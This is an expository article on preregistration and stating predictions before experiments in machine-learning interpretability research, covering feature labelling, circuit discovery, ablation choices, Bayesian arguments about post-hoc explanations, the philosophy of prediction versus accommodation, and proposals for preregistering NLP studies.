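# Preregistration and Stated Predictions in Machine Learning and Interpretability Research

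## What it means to state expected results before an experiment

Preregistration means making a dated record of a study's hypotheses, method and analysis before anyone has seen the results. Medical researchers and psychologists use it to separate claims that an experiment tested from claims that someone thought of afterwards and that happen to fit the results. Researchers who study neural networks adopted it later. Some register full plans, while others do less, such as posting a few dated probabilities or asking colleagues what they expect.

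A common task in interpretability, the research that tries to explain what happens inside a neural network, is labeling features, which are internal units that are each active on some texts and inactive on others. One feature is active on a sentence about the price of Densuke watermelons and on another about Oklahoma's state vegetable, the watermelon. Both sentences come from *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025). After seeing a dozen such texts, a researcher labels the feature "watermelon".

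The label fits, but it could hardly have failed to, since the researcher based it on those same texts. "Large fruit" might have fitted equally well. Suppose the researcher had then written down the label and what it predicts: the feature will fire on at least eight of ten new sentences about watermelons and at most one of ten about pumpkins, and the model will write less about watermelons when the feature is switched off. Any of these predictions can turn out false. If the feature fires on only six of the ten watermelon sentences, the researcher has a failed prediction to explain. Without a written prediction, the researcher could easily narrow the label to "record-breaking watermelons" and continue. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), an interpretability paper that sets numerical thresholds before its analysis, defends them on the ground that nobody can quietly narrow a claim that has already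 missed one.

Tian and colleagues ran the first of these tests on a large scale. They took 15 texts on which a feature fired, had a language model write ten more like them, and counted how many of the new texts made the feature fire. Of 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 on a standard measure of interpretability, 82 (about one in sixteen) fired on at most half of the new texts, and 23 fired on at most a fifth. Nobody could have identified these features from the original texts, because every feature fires on its own examples. The true rate may well be different, since the team had to drop about four fifths of the features it sampled because they either fired too rarely or did not fire on shortened versions of their own examples.

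Switching the feature off also needs its own prediction. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) adopt a working definition under which a feature represents a concept only if it responds reliably to the concept in the input and changing the feature changes the concept's role in the output. Automatic labels are based only on how the feature responds to input. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) treat every description of a feature as a hypothesis. They rate a label as weak evidence if it rests only on selected examples. They rate it higher if it predicts which unseen texts will and won't activate the feature, and higher still if it also holds up against near misses and deliberate counterexamples.

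### Terms from interpretability

A neural network turns an input into an output through successive layers of numbers called activations. A *feature* is a single unit, or a direction in the space of activations, that researchers interpret as representing a concept. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) defined features as linear combinations of many neurons' activations.

Researchers often find features with a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE). This second network learns to convert the model's activations into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zero on any one input, and then to rebuild the activations from that list. Its training rewards accurate rebuilding and few active features, but not a match with human concepts, so the features' labels need testing.

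A *circuit* is a set of connected network parts that, according to the researcher, together carry out a particular behaviour. *Position* (2026) argues that interpretability papers should declare the assumptions behind their causal claims. It discusses a prominent circuit from 2023, in the language model GPT-2, for identifying who receives something in a sentence, such as the person to whom John gives a drink.

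The researchers behind that circuit used *activation patching*, which means replacing part of the network's activity on one input with its activity on another to see whether the output changes. A change shows that the replaced part can affect the output, but not quite that the network normally works that way. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case in which the patch changed the answer through a route that was unused before the intervention.

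A *linear probe* is a simple classifier trained to predict a property, such as whether a film review is favourable, from a neural network's activations. Probes detect whether the network encodes a property, but not whether the network uses it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists this limit among the field's known weaknesses.

### Terms for plans and predictions

A *prior* is what a researcher believes about a question before seeing the result, expressed as a probability where possible. A *credence* is the probability a person gives to a stated outcome, such as 70% for "the feature fires on at least eight of the ten new sentences".

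*A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux, 2023) describes the usual process of *preregistration*. Researchers post their hypotheses, design and planned analysis on a public platform that timestamps the entry, follow the plan as closely as they can, and report any departures in the final paper. In a *registered report*, reviewers also assess the plan, and the journal accepts the paper before the experiment is run, whatever the outcome.

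It is harder to confirm that a prediction came before the results in neural network research than in a drug trial. A drug trial has no data until it enrols people, but a researcher can query a released language model at any time. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) points out that a researcher can run an analysis, look at the results, revise the analysis and run it again before registering anything. The date on a plan then shows only when the researcher posted it, and a reader has to trust that nobody had already seen results.

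*Post-hoc storytelling* means fitting an explanation to a result already seen and presenting the explanation as if the result had tested it. The best-known form is HARKing, the social psychologist Norbert Kerr's term for "hypothesising after the results are known". Søgaard and colleagues distinguish HARKing, which changes the hypothesis to fit the experiment, from fishing, which changes the experiment until it supports the hypothesis. Researchers can do either without being dishonest. In *The Preregistration Revolution*, Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues put much of the blame on hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once it has happened. A researcher can sincerely remember having expected a result that would have surprised them the day before, and a prediction written beforehand lets them check that memory.

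*Researcher degrees of freedom* are the defensible choices of data, method, metric and reporting that a researcher can make after seeing how each affects the result. Choi, in *Preregistration and Predictivism*, borrows an example from the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken. A social scientist expects Democrats to do better on a maths test when the questions concern healthcare, and Republicans to do better when they concern the military. The researcher could justify analysing only men, because they may be more ideological, or equally well only women, because they may be more sensitive to context. The researcher can therefore justify analysing whichever group shows the effect, and can benefit from this choice even if they run only one analysis.

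*Exploratory research* looks for hypotheses, and *confirmatory research* tests a hypothesis fixed beforehand. Researchers who explore mainly want to avoid missing real effects, while those who confirm mainly want to avoid false positives. The Center for Open Science, which runs a large public registry, says the same data cannot be used both to generate a hypothesis and to test it. Both kinds of research are respectable, and Nosek and colleagues say explicitly that the purpose of preregistration is to distinguish them, without favouring either.

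### Why the order of story and result matters

Suppose a correct explanation of a network passes a certain test 80% of the time and an incorrect one passes 10% of the time. A researcher states one explanation, then runs the test, and the explanation passes. The likelihood ratio is the probability of that result if the explanation is correct divided by its probability if the explanation is incorrect, which is 0.8 / 0.1 = 8. By Bayes' rule, a reader multiplies the prior odds by this ratio. A reader who gave the explanation even odds before the test should now give it odds of 8 to 1, or a probability of about 89%.

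Suppose instead that the researcher sees the result first and then looks for an explanation. There are ten possible explanations, at most one of them is true, and each false one has an independent 10% chance of fitting the result.

- If none of the ten is true, they all fail to fit with probability 0.9^10, about 35%. At least one false story therefore fits about 65% of the time.
- If one of the ten is true, they all fail only when the true one misses (20%) and the nine false ones miss as well (0.9^9, about 39%). Some story therefore fits about 92% of the time.

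The probability that at least one story fits is 0.92 if one of the ten is true and 0.65 if none is. Learning that some story fits therefore gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.4 in favor of one being true, which raises a 50% probability to only 59%.

That figure concerns the ten stories as a group, but only one ends up in the paper. If the researcher picks it at random among those that fit, the likelihood ratio for that story against "none is true" is still 8, but the story started from a lower probability. A reader who gave 50% to the ten together gave each of them 5%, and should now give the one in the paper about 33%. If the researcher writes it up as the hypothesis that the experiment set out to test, a reader who believes this starts from 50%, multiplies the odds by 8, and arrives at 89%, which is too high.

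Real explanations overlap, so ten of them may behave more like four or five independent ones. But researchers don't count the explanations they try, and they have no reason to stop at ten. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that, where several explanations fit the same data, the chance of recovering a spurious one grows with the size and complexity of the space of hypotheses. Cheap experiments enlarge that space, because the researcher can vary the test as well as the explanation. Horton and colleagues doubt that preregistration brings much benefit when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) responds that low cost makes preregistration more necessary. The arithmetic supports this response, since with fifty independent tries, at least one false explanation fits 99.5% of the time.

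### Whether prediction counts for more in itself

Philosophers have disputed since the 1840s whether a successful prediction is better evidence for a theory than a good fit to facts already known, which they call *accommodation*. *Predictivism* is the view that prediction is better evidence. *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery* (Maher, 1988) lists Leibniz, Huygens, Whewell, Peirce and Popper among its supporters. William Whewell thought that a theory that correctly predicts something surprising cannot have done so by chance. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes serve to "impress the ignorant vulgar" and that scientists should not rely on them.

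Few people now think that timing alone determines how strongly evidence supports a theory. Astronomers knew of the anomaly in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein explained it, yet physicists took it as strong support for general relativity because he had not used it to construct the theory. Most of the debate is therefore about whether a theorist used the evidence to construct the theory, regardless of when the evidence was found.

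Data used to build a hypothesis can apparently still support it. Strong predictivists hold that prediction is superior in itself, and Ronald Giere argued that facts used to build a hypothesis provide no evidence for it because they never had a chance of refuting it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) sets out two counterexamples that look decisive. In Colin Howson's, someone draws many tickets, with replacement, from an urn of black and white tickets in unknown proportion, then proposes that the proportion in the urn is close to the proportion drawn. This hypothesis comes straight from the data, and the data support it very well. In Deborah Mayo's, a teacher calculates a class's average test score from the list of scores. The teacher was certain to find an average that fit, whatever the scores were. But Giere's argument requires that a false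 average would also have fit the actual scores, and it would not have.

Weak predictivists hold that successful prediction is a sign of something else that matters, but they disagree about what. In Maher's thought experiment, one person watches 99 coin flips, recites the sequence, and predicts that the next flip will be heads. Another person writes down all 100 outcomes beforehand and gets the first 99 right. Almost everyone trusts the second person more about the last flip. Maher's explanation is that 99 correct predictions are evidence of a reliable method, because the chance of guessing them all is (1/2)^99, or about 1 in 6 × 10^29. Even a slight prior suspicion that the person has a working method far outweighs a chance that small. Marc Lange changed the example so that the flips strictly alternate between tails and heads. The predictor's advantage then nearly disappears, since anyone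 can see the pattern and continue it.

According to Mayo, prediction tends to indicate a severe test, one that a hypothesis would probably fail if it were false. She gives the example of a study that compared many infant experiences, such as nursing and toilet training, with later traits such as nail-biting. The study found several high correlations, but so many comparisons would probably have produced several by chance alone.

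Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober link the value of prediction to overfitting, in which a theory fits the noise in its data as well as the pattern. They imagine Penny, who builds a theory on part of a data set and successfully predicts the rest, and Annie, who builds hers with all the data from the start. Penny's success is a reason to think that she did not overfit. It adds nothing, however, if a reader can inspect both theories and score them for fit, with a penalty for each adjustable parameter.

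The weak view seems right. If the researcher had picked one of the ten stories at random, written it down, and then seen it pass, its probability would have risen from 5% to about 30%. That is no better than the 33% for a story picked afterwards, so writing it down first would have added nothing. John Maynard Keynes argued in 1921 that a mere guess gains nothing from coming first, but that people who propose a hypothesis in advance usually have some prior ground for it, and that this ground adds the weight. Roger White, however, argues that prediction would keep some advantage even for a fully informed observer, because nobody can see completely how reliable their own methods of reasoning are.

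The case for preregistration does not depend on the strong view. Like Hitchcock and Sober's reader, who cannot inspect everything, a reader of a published paper cannot know how many explanations or analyses came before the one reported. Choi argues that each of the weak theories gives its own reason to preregister, and offers an example in the spirit of Lange. A paper reports 20 coin flips that alternate perfectly between heads and tails, which looks like a law. But the preregistered plan was for 35 flips, and when the other 15 are restored, the sequence has no apparent pattern.

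By contrast, Finnur Dellsén argues that accommodated data deserve more trust in one respect, because researchers who will fit their hypothesis to whatever they find have little motive to massage the data, unlike researchers with a prediction to protect. Choi answers that a registered plan removes much of the opportunity to massage data, at least for researchers who keep to it, but also reports that departures from registered plans are common.

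*Optimal Post-Hoc Theorizing* (2025) objects to the habit of treating theories made after the fact as unfalsifiable, since later data can still refute them. For example, the researcher invented the watermelon label after seeing the texts, but testing it on ten new sentences could still show that it is wrong.

### Where preregistration came from

The earliest scheme close to the modern one came from parapsychology, the study of alleged psychic powers. Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot (2019), in *Registered reports*, trace it to Martin Johnson, a professor at Utrecht. In 1974 he proposed that experimenters write the paper before collecting data and run the experiment only after an editor had promised to publish it. The *European Journal of Parapsychology* adopted a version of this in 1976. Medicine had kept trial registries since the 1960s to recruit patients, but researchers did not design them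 to reveal unpublished null results until the mid-1980s. The United States passed a law requiring registration of certain drug trials in 1997, and in 2005 a committee of leading medical editors made registration a condition of publication, according to the official chronology *History, Policies, and Laws*. Psychology followed after 2011, when a prestigious journal printed nine experiments by Daryl Bem that appeared to show people sensing the future. According to Wiseman and Watt (2026), in *Study preregistration*, critics drew the uncomfortable conclusion that Bem's methods resembled those of other psychologists. The first preregistered studies appeared on the Open Science Framework in 2012, and the journal *Cortex* began accepting registered reports in 2013. A later attempt to repeat 100 published psychology studies succeeded in fewer than half. Registered studies have often reported fewer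 positive results than unregistered ones. Machine-learning researchers began holding workshops on preregistration in 2019.

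## How stories fitted after the fact arise in interpretability research

In the earlier calculation, the researcher chose from ten explanations, which is a modest number. Someone looking for a circuit makes a series of choices, most of which have several defensible options, and can often see within minutes how each option changes the result. The published paper usually reports one combination of these options.

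Suppose a researcher wants to know how the small language model GPT-2 completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". The 2023 circuit for identifying recipients was proposed to explain this behavior, and researchers have studied it more than any other circuit in a language model. They usually test such a circuit with *ablation*. They overwrite the activity of everything outside the circuit and check whether the model still prefers "Mary" to "John".

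### The choices open in a circuit study

The researcher meets these choices in roughly this order:

1. **The model.** The researcher can try several models and report the one with the clearest circuit. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, compared nine training runs at each of four model sizes. Attention heads (parts that move information between words) that look back at the preceding word emerged at about the same point in training in every run, but their positions varied. A circuit described by its location may therefore exist in only one run.
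2. **The prompts.** Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that the 2023 circuit scores higher when the sentence starts with "John and Mary" than when it starts with "Mary and John".
3. **The layer and level of detail.** A circuit can consist of attention heads and MLP blocks (parts that process each word separately), or of single neurons, or of SAE features. In a feature study, the researcher also picks the layer.
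4. **The ablation.** The replacement activity can be all zeros, an average over many prompts, or the activity from one different prompt. The researcher can overwrite whole components or only the connections between them, at every word or only at some.
5. **The metric.** The researcher can measure how far the model favours "Mary" over "John", how probable it makes "Mary", or how much its predictions shift overall. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, warn that this choice can change which components rank as most important.
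6. **The threshold for "important".** Every component gets a score, and the researcher decides how high a score earns a place in the circuit.
7. **The examples shown.** A paper has room for a few, and the clearest ones are tempting.
8. **The name.** A head that pushes the output towards "Mary" could be a "name copier" or a "recipient finder". The second name claims more, and the same data might seem to support either.

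If each of the eight choices had only two defensible answers, there would be 2^8 = 256 versions of the study, and real studies have more. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) lists the options that published software and papers already offered for seven such choices and arrives at 18,480 versions for one model and one task. A researcher looking for a flattering result doesn't have to run every version and can stop at the first result that looks right.

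### Asserting an interpretation and testing it

In 2024 Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher and a persistent critic of the field, sorted safety-oriented interpretability work into five tiers of rigour:

- *Pontification*: researchers look at their results, propose an interpretation, and count that as success.
- *Basic science*: they use the interpretation to make a prediction, usually a simple one, and show that it holds.
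- *Streetlight or toy demonstrations*: they do something of a useful kind, but in a toy or hand-picked setting.
- *Useful engineering*: they show convincingly that interpretability does a useful task better than other machine-learning techniques.
- *Net safety benefit*: they show that the tool also reduces risk more than it speeds up AI capabilities.

Casper accepts that every science needs to propose interpretations, but complains that interpretability researchers often stop there. At the time, Casper thought interpretability work had barely entered the fourth tier and that none had reached the fifth.

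Writing down a prediction moves a study from the first tier to the second. Doing so would have exposed some, but not all, of the field's documented mistakes.

### Labels that fail on other texts

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, studied neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, an early language model from Google. They ran 164,246 questions from Quora through the model and read the ones that activated the neuron most. These were about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and others, so the neuron seemed to represent song titles. When they used Wikipedia passages, the top sentences began with dates and described events, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber in September 1940. When they used novels, the top sentences described people pulling things out of briefcases, pockets and coats.

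Neuron 221 was not unusual. Two annotators read sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set contained the sentences that most activated a neuron or random ones. Both annotators found a pattern for 20 of 25 neurons, but in only 4 of 29 random sets. Across four collections of text, neurons showed an average of 2.5 different patterns each. The team traced this partly to BERT placing similar sentences close together. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore tend to resemble one another, and because each collection occupies its own region, what those sentences have in common changes between collections.

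A prediction written in advance would have exposed the problem with the "song titles" label, but only if it covered text from outside Quora. The label would probably have held up on another batch of Quora questions, whereas a prediction that the neuron's top Wikipedia sentences would also concern songs would have failed.

As a control, the annotators also looked at random directions in BERT's activations, which nobody had reason to think meant anything. Both annotators found a pattern for 27 of the 33 directions. Testing a prediction about neurons alone would not have shown that random directions look just as meaningful.

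The same fault occurs with SAE features. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) examined a feature automatically labelled "mentions of living rooms". It identified English sentences containing the phrase almost perfectly, scoring 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. When the team translated the sentences into French, the score fell to 0.64, and the feature did not fire on the French phrase at all. A researcher who tested only English would not have known that the label was too broad. "Mentions of living rooms in English" is a good label, but a researcher who had predicted that the feature would work in French would have had to report the narrowing.

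### Circuits that change with the method

The team that found the 2023 circuit overwrote whole components with averages at specified words, and reported that the circuit recovered 87% of the full model's preference for the right name. Miller and colleagues repeated the test with other reasonable settings. Overwriting connections instead of components took the typical score well above 100%, meaning the circuit alone preferred "Mary" more strongly than the whole model did. Other settings gave scores below 0%, meaning the circuit preferred "John". Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging also gave a higher score than averaging first and then calculating the percentage. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same combination of settings.

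Nothing suggests that the original team chose its ablation method to get a better score. Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation partly determines which question is being asked. Ablating with zeros removes all information, including the information that a name should come next, so the circuit has to include the parts that work this out, whereas ablating with averages over similar prompts leaves that information in place. They demonstrated the effect of this choice on tiny networks built to run a known program. An earlier comparison had found that three algorithms for discovering circuits failed to recover the correct circuit fully. All three recovered it perfectly once the same kind of ablation was used to define the correct circuit and to run the algorithms.

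If the researchers had named the ablation in a plan beforehand, they could not have chosen it for its score. To learn how much the 87% depended on that choice, they would still have needed to predict a range, say 70% to 100%, and test it under several ablations.

Mahale measured this dependence across the whole grid. One of the seven discovery methods crashed every time, and many other versions produced no circuit that met the threshold, which left 7,561 circuits. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement of its size and which layers mattered most, like one a company might file under the EU's AI Act. Two versions picked at random produced different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement, from 41% of versions, attributed the behaviour to the early layers, and the next most common, from 28%, attributed it to the late layers.

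Much of the disagreement came from differences in circuit size. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, and looked only at which layers they implicated, 27% of pairs still disagreed. Random circuits of matching sizes disagreed 38% of the time, so the discovery methods do better than chance. The study covers one small model and one task, and the numbers could be quite different for others.

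Mahale had registered the grid and the thresholds in advance and had drafted an abstract for each possible outcome. If two researchers had instead each registered a single version, one could have honestly reported that the early layers were responsible, and the other that the late layers were. Preregistration stops a researcher from choosing among versions after seeing the results, but different versions can still lead to different conclusions.

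*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that circuits made of different parts can carry out the same computation, so two researchers who name different parts might still be describing one mechanism. Mahale tested this by checking whether pairs of circuits answered the same prompts correctly. Pairs agreed on 60% of prompts, but nearly all of this agreement would be expected by chance, given how often each circuit was right. Agreement beyond chance was 0.015 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The two results may be compatible, because *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* varied the inputs while Mahale varied mainly the method.

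Repeated searches can also find different circuits when the method stays fixed. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, redrew the prompts for a task 100 times and repeated the search each time. They found that small changes in the data could produce very different circuits, partly because the importance of a single connection varies a lot from prompt to prompt. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, attribute some of the variation to the model itself, which tends to use different circuits for differently worded prompts. Another part of the variation is that a circuit that does well on average can score terribly on individual prompts. They consider this largely benign and attribute it mostly to how researchers define the score. A written prediction does little to address sampling variation.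 The usual statistical remedy is to repeat the search and report how much the results vary.

A circuit can be consistent across prompts without being specific to its task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits for six tasks, including addition and the "John and Mary" task, in five models. They switched off each circuit and measured the damage to its own task and to the other five. Circuits made of attention heads and MLP blocks were consistent: with one standard discovery method, a median of 89% of the components that mattered for a single prompt belonged to the task's overall circuit. But switching off a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than switching off another task's. With a second method, the gap was 5.4 points. Circuits made of single neurons were much more specific to their tasks, but their overlap with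 the neurons that mattered for individual prompts was only about 4%.

Li and Subramani also compared the circuits that the two methods found for the same task. On a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical), these circuits overlapped by 0.23, while the first method's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. The choice of method therefore affected the circuit more than the choice of task did.

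A simple prediction would have helped here. Anyone who claims to have found the addition circuit should expect switching it off to harm performance on addition more than on multiple-choice questions. But to make this prediction, a researcher must first think of using multiple-choice questions as a control.

### Rival explanations that pass the same tests

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the field's criteria identify a single explanation. They trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit inside it, and they found 85 that reproduced its behaviour perfectly. On average, each circuit's neurons could be consistently interpreted as logic gates in 535.8 ways, giving about 45,500 explanations in total.

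The team also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for places in the network that might implement it. They tried only two algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each. In a match, replacing an internal value of the network changes the output exactly as it would in the algorithm. Most of these explanations contradict one another. When the team repeated the exercise on many small networks, none had exactly one circuit explanation.

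Writing predictions in advance would not have helped. A researcher could have picked one of the 159 matches beforehand and correctly predicted the outcome of every such replacement, but so could a rival who had picked the other algorithm. Separating the two explanations would require an experiment for which they imply different results. If no such experiment exists, it is reasonable to take the pragmatic view, which Méloux and colleagues discuss, that an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict and control the network.

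It is unclear how much of this carries over to large models. The team found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones, but that network is still very far from a language model.

Lan and colleagues describe a conflict of this kind between published papers. Chughtai and colleagues in 2023, and Stander and colleagues in 2024, proposed contradictory explanations of the same mechanism in a neural network. Both papers passed peer review and looked credible. A third paper, in 2025, brought the two accounts into one framework and concluded that each was partly correct. Differences in experimental method had prevented a direct comparison. Lan and colleagues want the field to develop shared auditing guidelines and a public platform for replications, criticisms and negative results that don't fit into papers.

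Preregistration by either team alone might well have changed nothing. Each account was partly correct, so each team could have registered predictions from its own account and seen many of them come true. It would have been more useful for both teams to agree on one experiment and one method, and to write down in advance the different results they expected.

### Random networks and weak baselines

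A label can predict a feature's activity well without describing anything the network learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models of various sizes and on versions of the same models with random parameters, which could not do anything useful with language. They had a language model label the features, then scored each label by how well a language model could use it to tell where the feature fires. In many settings, features from the random networks scored about as well as those from the trained ones.

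The scores did carry some information. They fell almost to chance when the team fed a trained model random noise instead of words, and the gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smallest models. Random networks probably scored well because they pass on much of the structure already present in text. A feature that fires on one particular word is easy to label, and the label predicts its firing well. In trained networks, but not in random ones, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words.

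Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised part of the SAE instead. They froze some of its values at their random starting points, so that it could not learn either which directions to use or which texts should activate each feature. These crippled SAEs nearly matched fully trained ones:

| Test | Partly random SAE | Fully trained SAE |
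|---|---|---|
| Interpretability of features | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting concepts with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Making targeted edits to the model | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The team also built artificial data from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic of two versions, three of four SAE designs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data but found only 7–9% of the features. The fourth found 43%.

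Casper's second tier does not protect against this, because the interpretability score already tests predictions and the random features pass it. A control exposed the problem by running the whole procedure on something that could not have learned the concepts. A bolder prediction might also have exposed it. For example, a researcher could predict that a "furniture" feature will fire on "sofa", "couch" and "settee" alike, and a single-word feature would fail that test.

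Kantamneni and colleagues tested SAEs against Casper's fourth tier, competition with other techniques on a useful task, and chose probing as the task. If SAE features correspond to concepts, a probe trained on a few of them might work better than an ordinary probe when data are scarce, unbalanced or wrongly labelled. The team collected 113 datasets, on questions such as whether a headline made the front page, and compared SAE probes with five ordinary methods.

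With so many SAEs and settings to choose from, one of them was bound to look good on any given dataset. The team therefore imagined a practitioner who picks the method that does best on one portion of the data and then scores it on a separate portion. Adding SAE probes to the options did not improve the final score on average, whether data were plentiful, scarce or unbalanced. For mislabelled data and for texts unlike the training texts, the team instead compared SAE probes directly with the other probes, and again found no advantage.

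Anthropic researchers reported in 2024 that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones when they drew on every word of a text instead of only the last. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this, the share of datasets on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the ordinary probes in that comparison used only the last word. When the team added an ordinary probe that could also use the whole text, the share fell to 8.7%.

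Much the same happened when the team used SAEs to look for faults in datasets. One feature seemed to pick out ungrammatical sentences that a well-known dataset had labelled grammatical. Another led the team to notice that the AI-written texts in a different dataset were more likely to end with a full stop than the human ones. Both findings seemed to need an SAE, until the team found that plain logistic regression could lead to them too. The grammar feature was still considerably more accurate than logistic regression on the mislabelled sentences, but the team writes that proper baselines overturned its early conclusions, which had favoured SAEs.

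A written prediction would not have prevented this. If the team had predicted that SAE probes would win more often when they could use the whole text, the prediction would have come true. The fault was in the comparison, and the remedy was to put as much work into the ordinary probes as into the SAE probes. Researchers can commit to that in a plan, but they still have to think of the right baseline.

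## Deciding which studies should commit to predictions

Researchers comparing SAE probes with ordinary probes overturned their own early conclusions by running more experiments, which they could hardly have listed in advance. Much interpretability research proceeds this way, with someone exploring a network, noticing something odd and following it up. A researcher who registered a plan for every hour of this work would learn less and would probably soon stop registering. But it is a problem when a paper presents a finding from such exploration as a hypothesis that the experiment tested. The commitment needed therefore depends on the claim, ranging from none for reporting an observation to a good deal for explaining how the model does something.

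### Ways to commit

The options below run roughly from least to most effort, except for the living document, whose cost depends on how often the plan changes.

- *A private dated note.* Before running the watermelon test, the researcher writes "70% that the feature fires on at least eight of the ten sentences" in a notebook. This takes a minute and guards against hindsight bias. It proves little to anyone else, because nobody can see which notes the researcher threw away.
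- *A public prediction.* The researcher posts the same sentence where colleagues will read it, so a miss is visible. The post usually leaves the method open, and the researcher could still choose ten easy sentences.
- *A registered plan.* The researcher also fixes the method and the analysis. Nobody can delete such a plan after submitting it, as Besançon, Nosek and colleagues (2024) point out in *Merits and Limits of Preregistration for Visualization Research*, so an abandoned study leaves a trace.
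- *A registered report.* Reviewers may catch a missing baseline while it is still cheap to add, but the researcher has to wait for them.
- *A living document.* The researcher registers a first plan and then a new version whenever the work changes it. Readers can see when each idea arrived, but a version written after a result does not turn that result into a test.

One project can use several of these. *Readable Is Not Steerable* (Modgil, 2026) studied what small neural networks learn about simulated fluids. Modgil committed probabilities to a repository before each exploratory stage and registered a full plan before each of three final tests. The project took about two weeks and 70 hours of computing on one consumer graphics card, so committing to predictions need not slow a small project much. An AI coding agent wrote all the probabilities except those marked as Modgil's, so they mostly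 record what the agent expected.

### The proposal for language research

Forde and Paganini (2019), in *The Scientific Method in the Science of Machine Learning*, accepted that "explorimentation", or poking around to see what happens, suits early research, but they wanted researchers to then state hypotheses before experimenting, as particle physicists do. Nobody can predict the best training settings for a new model, so Bell and Kampman (2021), in *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis*, suggested preregistering the range of settings to search or the method for choosing among them.

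In *Preregistering NLP research*, van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021) made the most detailed of these early proposals for natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language. They searched the field's main archive and found four papers that mentioned preregistration, only two of which shared a preregistration of their own. They mainly argue that answering questions about a study beforehand forces researchers to think through their method and state what they expect, which makes surprises and changes of plan easier to recognise later. In their experience this adds little work, especially when an ethics board already requires a similar description.

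Because one form would not suit every kind of study, they drafted several. These are some of the questions that set the forms apart:

| Kind of study | Questions to answer beforehand |
|---|---|
| Linguistic analysis | Which texts will you collect, how will you sample them, and when will you stop? If people annotate them, what is their background? |
| Experiment | What will you vary and what will you measure? Which settings and data will you use? How well do you already know the data, and how far did they shape your hypotheses? |
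| Reproduction | What would count as success or failure, and within what margin? Will you use the same code and contact the original authors? How much effort will you spend? |
| Error analysis | What counts as an error, and which kinds do you expect? How will you sample outputs? Will the judges use fixed categories? |

An interpretability paper may need more than one of these lists. The list for experiments fits an ablation study fairly well, but labelling a feature is closer to error analysis, in which a person reads many outputs and sorts them into categories. The question about sampling would have been useful for BERT's "song titles" neuron, whose label came only from Quora questions.

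Four years after the proposal, *Reproducibility* (2025), a paper on AI governance, noted that AI research venues still did not require preregistration.

### Objections to the proposal

Søgaard and colleagues replied to van Miltenburg's team with a dialogue between two invented philosophers, Socart, who doubts preregistration, and Zeny, who defends it. Søgaard and colleagues assume that reviewers assess each plan, so several of Socart's objections hardly apply to a researcher who keeps dated notes. Most of the objections are fears about what might happen, and a later section covers whether they came true in other fields.

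Socart's best example is a 2019 study by Pires and colleagues of multilingual BERT, a version of BERT trained on many languages. They found that what the model learned in one language carried over to others, even those in a different script, and carried over best between languages with similar structures. The model could also handle sentences that mix languages, and it did systematically worse on some language pairs. Socart asks how anyone could have foreseen these findings, or even which dimensions would matter. For example, the languages' ancestry might have mattered more than their structure.

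Zeny replies that the team could have defined the search space in advance, or called the work exploratory and registered nothing. The second option is better, because a predefined list might well have omitted the dimension that mattered. But once the team had seen the pattern, it could easily have tested it by predicting which ten of twenty untried language pairs would transfer better, and then checking.

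*Old hypotheses found after the fact.* Suppose Pires and colleagues had then found an earlier paper suggesting that transfer works best between similar languages. By citing it, they could have made an exploratory finding look like a test. Zeny says they should also cite the hypotheses that would have explained different results. That would help, but a researcher who has found a matching paper has little reason to look for the others. In the earlier arithmetic, a hypothesis chosen this way is one of the ten stories that happened to fit, no matter who first proposed it. A dated plan is a simpler solution because readers can check whether it includes the hypothesis.

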